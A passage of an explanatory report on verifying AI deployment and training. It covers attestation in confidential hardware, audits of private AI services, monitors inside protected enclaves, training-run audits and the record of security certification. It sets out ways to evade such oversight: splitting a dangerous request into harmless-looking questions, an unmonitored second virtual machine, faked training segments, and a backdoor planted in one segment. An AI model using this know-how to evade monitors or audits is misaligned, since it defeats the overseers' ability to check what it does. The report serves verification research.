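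Meta's log is unusual because it covers the prompts given to the model as well as the system images that run in the protected area. NCC Group (2025) reviewed proofs of transparency for both. A hash of the weights would not reveal a change to these prompts. However, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that reviewers could not reproduce the system image, which makes outside review harder.

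### What the reviewers found

Hess and colleagues work for Trail of Bits, a security firm that spent 12 weeks reviewing the WhatsApp system before its launch. The firm's summary page, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. NCC Group found another 21 in its separate review, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

One of the high-severity issues was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness, so a phone could not tell whether a report was old. Other issues among the 28 concerned anonymity. For example, the operator might be able to identify users by changing the encryption keys it gave them.

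In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits wrote that several of the flaws had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta had patched all of these. It also drew the general lesson that an attestation report does not reveal changes to inputs the machine does not measure. Suppose a program has a setting that makes it save every message. If the measurement covers the program but not the setting, the operator can turn saving on and the server will still produce a valid report.

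Tinfoil deals with this by including a configuration file in the launch measurement. According to Gloria Z, a small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects the GPUs' attestations, and adds the results to the report that the hardware signs. The method helps only with settings included in the file.

The review of Google's service was larger than many commercial security reviews are likely to be. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days and reported 11 issues: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk issues could let an attacker overload part of the system. The third was a timing attack, in which someone inside Google matches the time a phone authenticates with the time a request reaches the model. If only one person were using the service at the time, the match would be certain. Google replied that in practice the service has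 too many simultaneous users for this to work.

These counts do not show that Google's service is safer than Meta's, because different firms examined different designs, and the review of Google's service excluded the AMD-based platform on which its protected servers run. The reviewers also had to accept some evidence they could not check. To confirm that a crashing program would not save users' data to a file, they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff crashed three programs. They could not establish that user data never entered any other program.

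Apple also commissioned a conventional independent audit of its controls over provisioning, the process that prepares servers for use. Such an audit can support claims about how the machines entered the fleet, which a server's own report cannot fully establish.

### What users take on trust, and the price of avoiding it

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to user data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. The company could do so by having Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered front-end server, which would copy each request to another machine. A single rogue administrator should not be able to do this, because different teams' procedures protect Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs.

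Even then, the user's internet address would stay hidden from Google, because requests pass through relays run by two other companies, Cloudflare and Fastly. Google would need the relay operator's help to learn who sent a request, and the reviewers thought a court order was the most likely way to get it. WhatsApp also uses an outside relay, so its users too must assume that the relay operator and Meta don't collude. They must also trust the AMD and Nvidia hardware.

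Some of this trust is hard to remove. A chip normally needs unencrypted data to do calculations, so the company that designs and builds it could add a hidden way to copy the data out. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this problem in principle by letting a computer calculate with encrypted data. Another approach splits the calculation among several providers so that none of them sees all the data. Anderson and colleagues note that these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

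Confidential hardware slows a model far less than zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. At the slowdowns Nvidia reported for serving a Qwen model on B300 GPUs, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 10.1 and 10.8 seconds. Zero-knowledge proofs slow the calculation by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z. A thousandfold slowdown would turn the same 10 seconds into nearly three hours.

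Nvidia has an interest in reporting a low figure, and its test does not include the relays and extra servers that a private service needs. The test also does not apply to Google's TPUs. Still, the gap between a few per cent and a factor of a thousand is wide enough to explain why companies have chosen hardware, even though they must trust its makers.

### Testing a model that the evaluator cannot see

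The same equipment could help an independent evaluator and a developer who don't trust each other. The evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, since anyone with a copy could run the model or give it away.

A protected area, such as the one in which Imamura would run safety tests, can keep both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions secret. The developer and evaluator first agree on a test program and inspect it. A machine then starts the program and produces an attestation report. The developer has encrypted the weights and releases the key only after checking the report, a safeguard Gloria Z also recommends for commercial services. The evaluator can do the same with the questions. The program then runs the test inside the protected area and releases only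 the results the two sides agreed on.

Both the developer and the evaluator have to read the program carefully. If it could print any part of its memory, it might reveal the weights to the evaluator. It would also reveal much about the questions if it gave the developer every answer in full, which would spoil them for the next test.

Despite the prototype in *Attestable Audits*, evaluators are still further from using attestation routinely than the phone companies are. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that research on such protocols had used a small model inside a processor's protected area, and that the techniques still needed testing with frontier models and in production. Memory should be less of an obstacle on the protected racks of 72 GPUs that Nvidia now describes, but with a larger model, the two sides also have more chips and firmware to check.

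### Privacy from the operator and public oversight

The commercial services mainly help users check whether anyone else can read their data. A regulator would usually want to check something else, such as whether the company serves the model that evaluators tested. None of the 11 issues in the review of Google's service concerned what the model might help a user do. That scope was reasonable for a privacy review, but a regulator would have learned little about safety even from a perfect result.

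But the two purposes overlap more than this suggests. In *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, Meta explains that attested code lets it enforce limits on what a server uses data for. The same mechanism could enforce a regulator's rules. Meta's log of prompts and Apple's published software would already help an inspector check whether a company had changed something.

Gloria Z builds a strategy on this overlap. An auditor who checks an attestation report does almost the same thing as the software on a customer's phone. A company could therefore let a regulator or treaty inspector request reports from all its servers without showing them any user's data. Customers already want private AI, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for most of the technology this requires. An auditor outside government could also check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

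The argument is strongest for a domestic regulator worried mainly about a company that cuts corners, which is roughly the kind of opponent privacy products are designed to guard against. When the parties are rival states, the operator might have years of physical access to the chips and influence over the manufacturer, and Gloria Z considers the biggest problem to be hardware that outsiders cannot audit.

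### Monitoring inside the protected area

Privacy can also work against safety. An operator that cannot read requests will not notice when someone asks for help with a weapon. If the server deletes everything after each answer, investigators will find no record there.

One response is to run the monitor inside the protected area. In Gloria Z's version, the attested software passes every request through a safety filter and sends suspicious ones to a second private system, which decides what to do under its own published rules. The software also records how much computing each request used and adds a summary to a tamper-evident log at regular intervals. An auditor can confirm that the filter is in place without reading any conversations, and users can confirm that the software discloses only what the rules allow.

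Google's service already runs an output filter in protected servers. The filter checks answers against the company's policies and looks for copyrighted material. The WhatsApp system that NCC Group reviewed also includes a second language model that filters the output. These filters enforce the companies' own rules. A regulator that wanted different rules, or a report on how often a filter acted, would need the companies to change the software.

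Google's service also limits each device's usage without identifying the user. The phone creates a token and disguises it mathematically. Google's server checks that the device is genuine and has not made too many requests, then signs the token without being able to read it. The phone removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. When the phone later presents the token, the relay can verify that Google signed it, but Google can't tell which device it came from.

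But this design makes some kinds of misuse harder to detect. According to Anderson and colleagues, it prevents Google from telling whether two requests came from the same person. A user who divided a dangerous project into fifty harmless-looking questions could get each one past the filter. To catch this, the monitor would have to store earlier requests and connect them, which would sacrifice some of the privacy the service is meant to provide.

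The facts a monitor is allowed to disclose can still reveal too much. Counters that record a chip's activity would help an auditor compare the declared work with the work done, but researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from protected virtual machines, in attacks known as CounterSEVeillance. A minute-by-minute log of blocked requests might also identify the only person online at the time. A weekly total would be safer for users, but the auditor would learn about blocked requests later.

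A monitor also covers only the requests that reach it. Gloria Z points out that the same physical machine can run a second protected virtual machine with a different model and no filter, and that the isolation between the two keeps the first from detecting the second. Every report from the attested service could be accurate while the second virtual machine ran. This may not matter to a customer, whose own data is still private, but it would matter a great deal to an inspector enforcing a limit on computing. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and diverts 1 per cent of their capacity. The diverted share would perform 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in the draft treaty described earlier, in about 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

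## How could a training run be audited?

An attested server can show which weights it is running, but not how the developer trained them. Several rules depend on that training history, including the European threshold of 10^25 operations, which applies to the computing used to train a model. An evaluator who suspects that a developer trained a model on the test questions also needs to know what data the developer used.

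Researchers have proposed three main ways to get this evidence. A developer could keep a record of the run and let an auditor repeat parts of it. A security processor beside each accelerator could meter the work as it happens. Or monitors on the network cables could hash the traffic, so the operator cannot change its account later. All three are much better at detecting false records than at finding unrecorded work.

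### Why training is harder to check than serving

An auditor can check one answer from a deployed model by repeating a calculation that takes seconds. But a frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, so repeating it would cost about as much as the original. The auditor would also need the training data and code, which the developer has good reason to keep secret.

Even a full repeat might not be conclusive. Training usually starts from random weights, and two honestly conducted runs with different starting weights produce different but equally valid models. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues point out in *SciCheck* (2026) that there is then no single correct result to compare with the developer's.

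Starting from the same weights helps, but rounding can still make the results differ. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the format cannot store and rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0. Different chips add in different orders. One short multiplication came out as 0 on Nvidia's L40S and as 0.0020 on its A100. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so such differences can build up over a run.

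Confidential hardware could in principle attest to a training run without anyone having to repeat it. But Ansari notes that frontier runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which is more than a single protected rack can hold.

### Keeping a transcript and repeating parts of it

A short stretch of training is easier to repeat than a whole run. If the auditor starts from the same weights and uses the same batches of data in the same order, an honest repeat should finish very close to the developer's result. Jia and colleagues used this in 2021 to build a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals and lists the data used between them. The auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one and compares the weights.

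Shavit adapted the idea for regulators in 2023, in a proposal that Ansari summarises. Firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later read the logs from a sample of chips. The developer would supply a training transcript, a detailed record of the run, and the verifier would test whether the logged hashes match it. A hash that matched nothing in the transcript would suggest that the chip had done work the developer left out.

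The developer and the verifier would repeat segments of the training run on a neutral cluster that both trust, so the developer would not have to send its data and weights to the verifier's own machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this partial workload re-running and also credits 2023 work by Choi and colleagues. Shavit left secure and efficient protocols for checking transcripts to future research.

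Other researchers have tried to audit training without repeating any of it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. AICert extends the TPM's start-up measurements to training by linking hashes of the training code and data to a hash of the finished weights in one certificate.

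AICert worked only for fine-tuning on publicly available online data, and only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it. Its certificate relies on TPM measurements, which are only as trustworthy as the software that supplies them, in this case the program that loaded the data and ran the training.

Such a certificate shows which file the developer used for fine-tuning, but someone still has to work out how training on that file affects the model. Aguirre and Millet therefore overstate what the certificate can do when they suggest that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Their own list of future work includes detecting poisoned datasets.

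### Metering every accelerator

The second design is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Each accelerator shares a sealed enclosure with another chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all instructions and data passing in or out. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the guarantee processor wipes its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

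*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how processors can count the operations in a training run. Each intermediate result travels with a verifiable record of the computing that went into it. The next processor adds its own work to the record and passes it on. An auditor can trace the records back to the random starting weights and add them up to get the total for the finished model.

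Adding up the receipts can count the same work more than once, because chips in a cluster constantly combine their results. Suppose two chips each do one unit of work per step and then merge their results. After the first step, both hold a result that took two units. If each chip adds one unit in the second step and the processors simply sum the two receipts, they get six units, although the chips have done only four. After ten steps, this method would give a total of 2,046 units instead of 20. The receipts must therefore record where each operation came from, so that the processors count it only once.

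The same method can show that a model was trained on no more than a certain amount of data. Proving that a developer did not use a certain kind of data is harder. The paper's simplest suggestion is to verify that all the data came from known, audited datasets, which would rule out any private collection the auditors had not seen.

FlexHEG could also enforce rules. Its guarantee processor could stop a forbidden run, which makes it more directly useful for safety than a transcript that helps an auditor discover the run afterwards. Ansari describes one version in which the chip needs a time-limited licence to keep working, and another in which a majority of a group of governments must approve certain operations. The designers, Petrie and colleagues, concede that fully automatic checks on the device are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

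Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator by handling all its traffic. The designers expect early versions to compromise on security, and think that high physical security could take several years to achieve. Petrie has separately proposed putting thousands of small metering circuits inside the accelerator. Ten thousand of them, at under 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. That design has no single point of failure, but it also lacks a single sealed boundary to protect the circuits.

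A meter on each chip is more informative if the auditor also knows which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, which could help verify a cluster's configuration.

### Hashing the traffic and repeating samples on site

The third design leaves the accelerators unchanged and monitors the network cables. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using network taps to verify an agreement between rival states. Operators could add the taps to existing data centres, and Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

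A tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. A simple fixed-function device hashes the copied packets in batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes through a split in the optical fibre and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job.

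Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data into a small sealed area inside the data centre. This area has no connection to the outside network and contains at least three sets of computers, because rivals may not trust each other's chips. One set is trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared calculation and compares its verdict with the others. Only a minimal verdict leaves the area.

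Each party's computers can repeat the calculation on a fast but untrusted accelerator. A small trusted device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so the accelerator cannot pass the check by copying it.

If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the operator has failed the check. If the data match but the repeated calculation gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job or a fault may have occurred, so the parties investigate. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the area until someone finds out why. Cankaya warns that treating every technical fault as a deliberate violation would soon destroy an agreement, but dismissing every mismatch as a fault would give cheats a ready excuse.

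The design is more complete for serving models than for training them. A group of a few hundred accelerators can serve a model by itself, and the requests and answers that cross the group's boundary show fairly directly what it is doing. Training usually runs across many more machines, so the verifier would have to put the boundary around the entire cluster or tap its internal links, which carry far more data. Engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at the speeds of those links.

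The operator might also send data around the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second and considers eliminating them unrealistic. At one kilobit per second, sending 400 billion weights of eight bits each would take about 100 years. A short but valuable answer would take seconds, so the limit protects much better against removing a newly trained model than against secretly using one.

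### How many records an auditor must check

Transcripts and taps both rely on random sampling. Suppose a fraction f of the committed records is false. A random check misses the false ones with a probability of 1 − f, and k checks all miss with a probability of (1 − f)^k. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the records are false and the auditor checks 300, the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The auditor catches the operator about 95 per cent of the time. Cankaya gives these values:

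| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks are as informative for a million records as for a billion. The auditor needs about 3/f checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection. A lower chance might deter a state that would suffer badly from exposure.

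However, a small fraction of a very large fleet's computing can be a dangerous amount. For example, 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of it would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. The draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations is only 0.08 per cent of this, so the auditor would need about 3,800 checks rather than 300, which is still a small number for a fleet of that size.

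Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small models. In each test, a cheating developer trained for part of a run and made up the rest, and the verifier repeated 10 randomly chosen segments of 50 training steps each. When 10 per cent of the run was faked, the formula predicted that at most 35 per cent of runs would pass, and 31 to 49 per cent did, depending on the type of model. When 30 per cent was faked, the predicted maximum was 3 per cent, and 2 to 4 per cent passed. When half was faked, the predicted maximum was 0.1 per cent, and none passed. Most of the excess over the predictions came from one type of model, for which 22 of 45 runs passed with 10 per cent faked. In 21 of those 22 runs, the verifier had selected none of the faked segments.

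They also tried to detect faked runs without rerunning any of the training, using statistics such as the size of each change to the weights. The cheats had copied genuine statistics from earlier in the run and added a little noise. The best detector ranked a faked run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which segments will be checked. If the auditor reveals a few choices after each stage of training, an operator who knows the total number of checks can wait until the last one and fake everything after it without being caught. The auditor should therefore draw the sample after the operator has committed the whole run, or decide independently whether to check each segment, so that earlier choices don't reveal later ones.

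Sampling is also likely to miss a single bad act, such as a developer planting a backdoor by altering one segment and training honestly the rest of the time. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier would have had only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of drawing the altered segment. That is too low for an audit meant to rule out sabotage, though it could be acceptable for one meant to measure the total computing in a run.

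Because the sample can be small, even very slow checks may be practical for serving. Cankaya bases an estimate on a zero-knowledge proof that took 803 seconds on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for checking training.

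### When an honest repeat does not match

The formula also assumes that checks detect every false record and never reject a true one. If each check detects a false record only half the time, the chance of detection in the 300-check example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Rejecting true records is just as serious, because if rounding made 1 per cent of them fail, an honest operator would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks, the same as a cheat with 1 per cent false records.

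The auditor therefore has to decide how large a mismatch to allow. Nguyen and colleagues divided the distance between the repeated and claimed final weights by the distance the weights moved during the repeat:

error = |repeated end − claimed end| / |repeated end − start|

The error is 0 for an exact match and 1 if the cheat skipped the segment and resubmitted the starting weights. The verifier set the tolerance by repeating segments of its own honest training run. For image classifiers, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because the GPU did not repeat some operations exactly. With a tolerance of 0.84, a developer could miss the correct result by most of the distance the weights had moved during the segment and still pass. One partly faked segment, in which the cheat had computed 35 of the 50 steps, passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

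The complete method rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs for the image classifiers and none for the other two types of model. It took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model to set the tolerance. Repeating the 10 segments took less than 1.5 seconds. No auditor could afford a reference run for a frontier model, so a practical scheme would need another way to set the tolerance.

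These were also easy conditions for the verifier. The models had at most about 500,000 parameters, while Llama 4 Maverick has about 800,000 times as many. The cheats also did not adapt to the test, although earlier research had shown that a cheat can construct proof-of-learning records that pass with less computation than honest training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial repeats as an unsolved problem. A cheat could also commit honest segments from one run and submit the weights of another. The auditor can prevent this by checking that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the final hash matches the submitted model's hash.

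If auditors could repeat a computation exactly, they would not need a tolerance. Badash and colleagues fed specially chosen numbers into Nvidia chips to work out how the chips add and round. When multiplying 16-bit numbers, chips of the Ampere generation add the first eight products to the running total and then add the other eight, whereas Hopper chips add all sixteen at once. The team wrote software that copies each procedure on an ordinary processor. In 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices, the software matched the GPU's result to the last bit. The team has not yet built it into a complete model.

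*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports repeating inference (running a trained model) with exactly the same results. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among the chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. It must also avoid operations in which the order of addition depends on chance timing. Auditors could then check a sample with tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however much work the operator did. Neither this result nor *Hawkeye* covers training across many chips, where the order of addition also depends on how the chips combine their results.

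### Work that nobody recorded

Sampling can find false records only among those the operator has committed to. Suppose a company trains one model on monitored machines and records everything honestly, but trains another on machines the auditor doesn't know about. None of the committed records are false, so checking any number of them would not reveal the second training run.

Baker and colleagues therefore separate declared from undeclared computing. Verifiers first confirm that the declared work was what the operator claimed. They must then account for all use of known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

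For known data centres, the verifier can compare capacity with declared work, as Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020. For example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days provide 43.2 million chip-hours. If the operator gives verified explanations for 97 per cent of them, about 1.3 million remain unexplained. With each chip running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, those hours could supply almost 1.9 × 10^24 operations, well over the draft treaty's threshold. The operator would have to explain at least 98.4 per cent of the chip-hours to show that the rest could not have been enough for a forbidden run.

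The operator could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. A job that runs for 70 days at 40 per cent of peak speed does the same amount of work as one that runs for 80 days at 35 per cent. An operator that ran the faster job but declared the slower one would gain ten days for something else. Verifiers therefore need a good estimate of how fast each job could have run, and Baker and colleagues also list making that estimate as an open problem.

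Power meters could provide a separate check on what the chips were doing. In most large training runs the chips work in step, calculating and then exchanging results, so a data centre's power use follows a repeating pattern. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since estimated this in simulations. When an operator declared that it was only serving a model and made no effort to hide its training, the paper's detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

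Of eight ways tested to hide the rhythm of training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small training experiments, this trick required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. These figures are promising for a cheap meter, but nobody has yet confirmed them with an uncooperative operator in a real data centre.

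An audit also has to account for chips that are said to be idle. Cankaya suggests filling their memory with random data, which would leave no room for a model, and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of that data at short notice. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours.

Another approach is to prevent large runs on certain machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes small groups of chips whose outside connections are too slow for the groups to train together. New training methods are weakening this restriction. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and a run called INTELLECT-1 whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

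The same methods help an operator spread a run across sites that nobody monitors. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates chip tracking, whistleblowing programmes, intelligence work and limits on unregistered hardware as the most effective responses. It predicts that limiting data centres' bandwidth and monitoring internet traffic would fail against a determined developer. Splitting a run can also keep it below a reporting threshold. Ansari quotes a calculation that someone could have disguised the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the language model BLOOM as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

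Firmware logs, guarantee processors and taps can show how chips spent their time, but only for chips on which the operator has installed them. Proving that no forbidden run took place therefore still requires a complete count of chips.

### How soon these methods could be ready

Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or production system exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The ratings most relevant to training audits are:

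| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Register of chips | Near-term |
| Attestation of AI workloads in trusted execution environments | Requires R&D |
| Training transcripts and proof-of-learning | Requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
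| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

The low rating for transcripts still seems fair. Nguyen and colleagues have now run spot-checks on real training, but they used tiny models and did not implement the public record of commitments that their scheme requires. This is far from a system that could withstand a government. The rating for attestation was based partly on the lack of support for several GPUs at once, a problem that Nvidia's newer racks have reduced.

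Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering. It would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Brundage and colleagues hoped that their strictest audits might be ready by late 2027, and audits on that schedule would have to work with existing chips.

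That is the main attraction of network taps, which Ansari's list does not include. Cankaya's goal is a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, using parts that companies already sell. The design is still a draft, and Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes in it. Several important parts have not yet passed a practical test, including the device that would remove hidden messages from network traffic.

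Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around both on-chip and external monitoring until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, so states could start with those. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a secret run, how loyal those people are, and how well they can lie.

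## How well have past security certificates predicted security?

Each method described so far requires outsiders to trust some component, such as the key inside a chip, a guarantee processor or the device that hashes network traffic. Governments and banks have relied on independent certificates for such components for decades, so the certificates have a track record, which includes serious flaws in the type of chip that signs attestation reports.

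### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, covers products ranging from smart cards to operating systems. The maker begins an evaluation by writing a security target, which lists the security functions the maker claims and specifies which parts of the product will be evaluated. Many makers start from a protection profile, a template of requirements for one class of product, such as firewalls, usually written by a group of companies.

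The maker sends the security target and supporting evidence to a private laboratory. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the laboratory checks that the evidence matches the claims, then does its own testing and vulnerability analysis. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The security target and a summary report become public, but the laboratory's detailed report does not.

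*SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes the work from a former evaluator's point of view. The evaluator unpacks a router and follows the maker's instructions to set it up in the exact configuration being evaluated. The evaluator then presents it with deliberately broken key certificates and watches the network traffic to see whether the router rejects them for the right reason. The process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

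Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and measure how deeply the laboratory examined the product. At higher levels the maker must supply more detailed evidence, and the laboratory must check more of it. A level does not measure how many flaws remain, and it applies only to the claims in the security target. For example, one version of Windows held an EAL4 certificate that assumed friendly users and competent administrators, which few buyers would have guessed from the number. The United States has since dropped the levels and requires each product to match a protection profile exactly.

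In either system, the certificate applies to a single configuration of the product. It does not cover functions outside the boundary, even if customers use those most.

Countries limit how far they accept each other's certificates. European states recognised each other's certificates up to about assurance level EAL4, or higher for a few products such as smart cards, while the wider international arrangement typically stopped at EAL2, according to CyberCercle (2026). The European Union is replacing the European arrangement with its own scheme, the EUCC. ENISA's *EUCC in Application!* (2025) gives 27 February 2025 as the first day member states could issue EUCC certificates. Since March 2026 the EU's older national schemes may not issue new certificates, according to the certification body atsec. The EUCC is voluntary and still uses Common Criteria evaluations, so it has most of the same strengths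 and weaknesses.

### How FIPS 140 works

FIPS 140 is a narrower American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. The maker again hires a laboratory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner review the results and validate the module at one of four levels.

The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019. NIST allowed agencies to put modules validated under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, into new systems until 21 September 2026, when the remaining validations moved to a historical list. According to *FIPS 140-3*, a page from the consultancy Encryption Consulting, the new version adds a section on side channels, which leak information through effects such as how long a calculation takes. Several of the failures below involved side channels.

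Validation can be slow even after the laboratory has finished. An Intel network module spent at least 341 days in NIST's queue, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer, before reaching the final stage in May 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

### Certified products that failed

Taiwan's government issued identity cards that citizens used to sign tax returns and other documents online. Each card generated its own RSA key, which is secure only if nobody else can guess the two large prime numbers it is built from. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues examined more than two million of the public keys and worked out the matching private keys for 184 of them. Of those 184, 103 shared a prime with another card's key, which should never happen if the cards choose their primes at random. One prime appeared in 46 keys.

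Germany had certified the cards' chip at EAL4+, and the United States and Canada had validated the finished card at FIPS 140-2 Level 2, according to SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*. Two different laboratories had done the testing.

About one key in 11,000 was breakable. If the bad keys were spread evenly, a laboratory that generated 1,000 keys would have had roughly an 8 per cent chance of producing a bad one. But Bernstein and colleagues concluded that the cards did not test their source of randomness before making a key and did not process its output, although standards such as FIPS 140 require both. An evaluator could have checked the design for these precautions without first finding a bad key.

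The authorities replaced only the cards whose keys shared a prime. The other 81 breakable keys came from the same faulty process, and Bernstein and colleagues argued that the government should have revoked every key from that generation of cards.

In 2017, researchers discovered a larger failure, which they named ROCA. A software library in Infineon chips produced RSA keys whose private half an attacker could calculate from the public half. The flaw affected around 800,000 Estonian identity cards, held by more than half the population, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) by the country's Information System Authority (RIA). In theory, an attacker could have signed documents in a cardholder's name. Estonia suspended the key certificates of 760,000 cards in November. A month later, about 330,000 cards had received a software update.

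Estonia got little warning of the flaw from its certificates. The cards' manufacturer claimed to have told the authorities in June, but Postimees reported that officials called the message very vague and said they had learned of the flaw from Czech researchers in late August. An Austrian company had also sent a memo to EU members in June, but the memo named two other affected products, whose certificates could be traced to a different chip from the one in Estonia's cards. Both chips contained the same faulty library, but only someone who knew that could connect the memo to Estonia's cards.

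TPM-FAIL, published in 2019, is more relevant to AI verification. It showed that several Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) took slightly different amounts of time to produce a signature depending on secret values, and that an attacker could use the differences to recover the private key. Anyone who recovered a TPM's attestation key could sign false reports about the machine's software. One of the vulnerable chips held both a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140-2 validation.

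In 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roche described a similar timing flaw, EUCLEAK, in Infineon's library for another type of signature. Roche notes in *EUCLEAK* that Infineon marketed one of the affected chip families as suitable for certification up to EAL6+. TPMs were again among the affected products. Germany's certification authority issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports. The authority left it to manufacturers further along the supply chain to tell their own customers.

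### What thousands of certificates show

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how common security failures are among certified products. For *sec-certs*, they collected the public records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active. Their software compared product names, makers and version numbers with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89 per cent of the matches were correct.

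They found at least one known vulnerability in 362 of the certified products, or about 7 per cent. This is not a failure rate, because the software could link only 684 certificates to any product record in the database. Roughly half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that proportion is misleading too, because the database describes products mainly to record which ones are vulnerable. The matching also ignored which parts of a product had been evaluated, so some of the flaws were in parts that the laboratory was never asked to examine.

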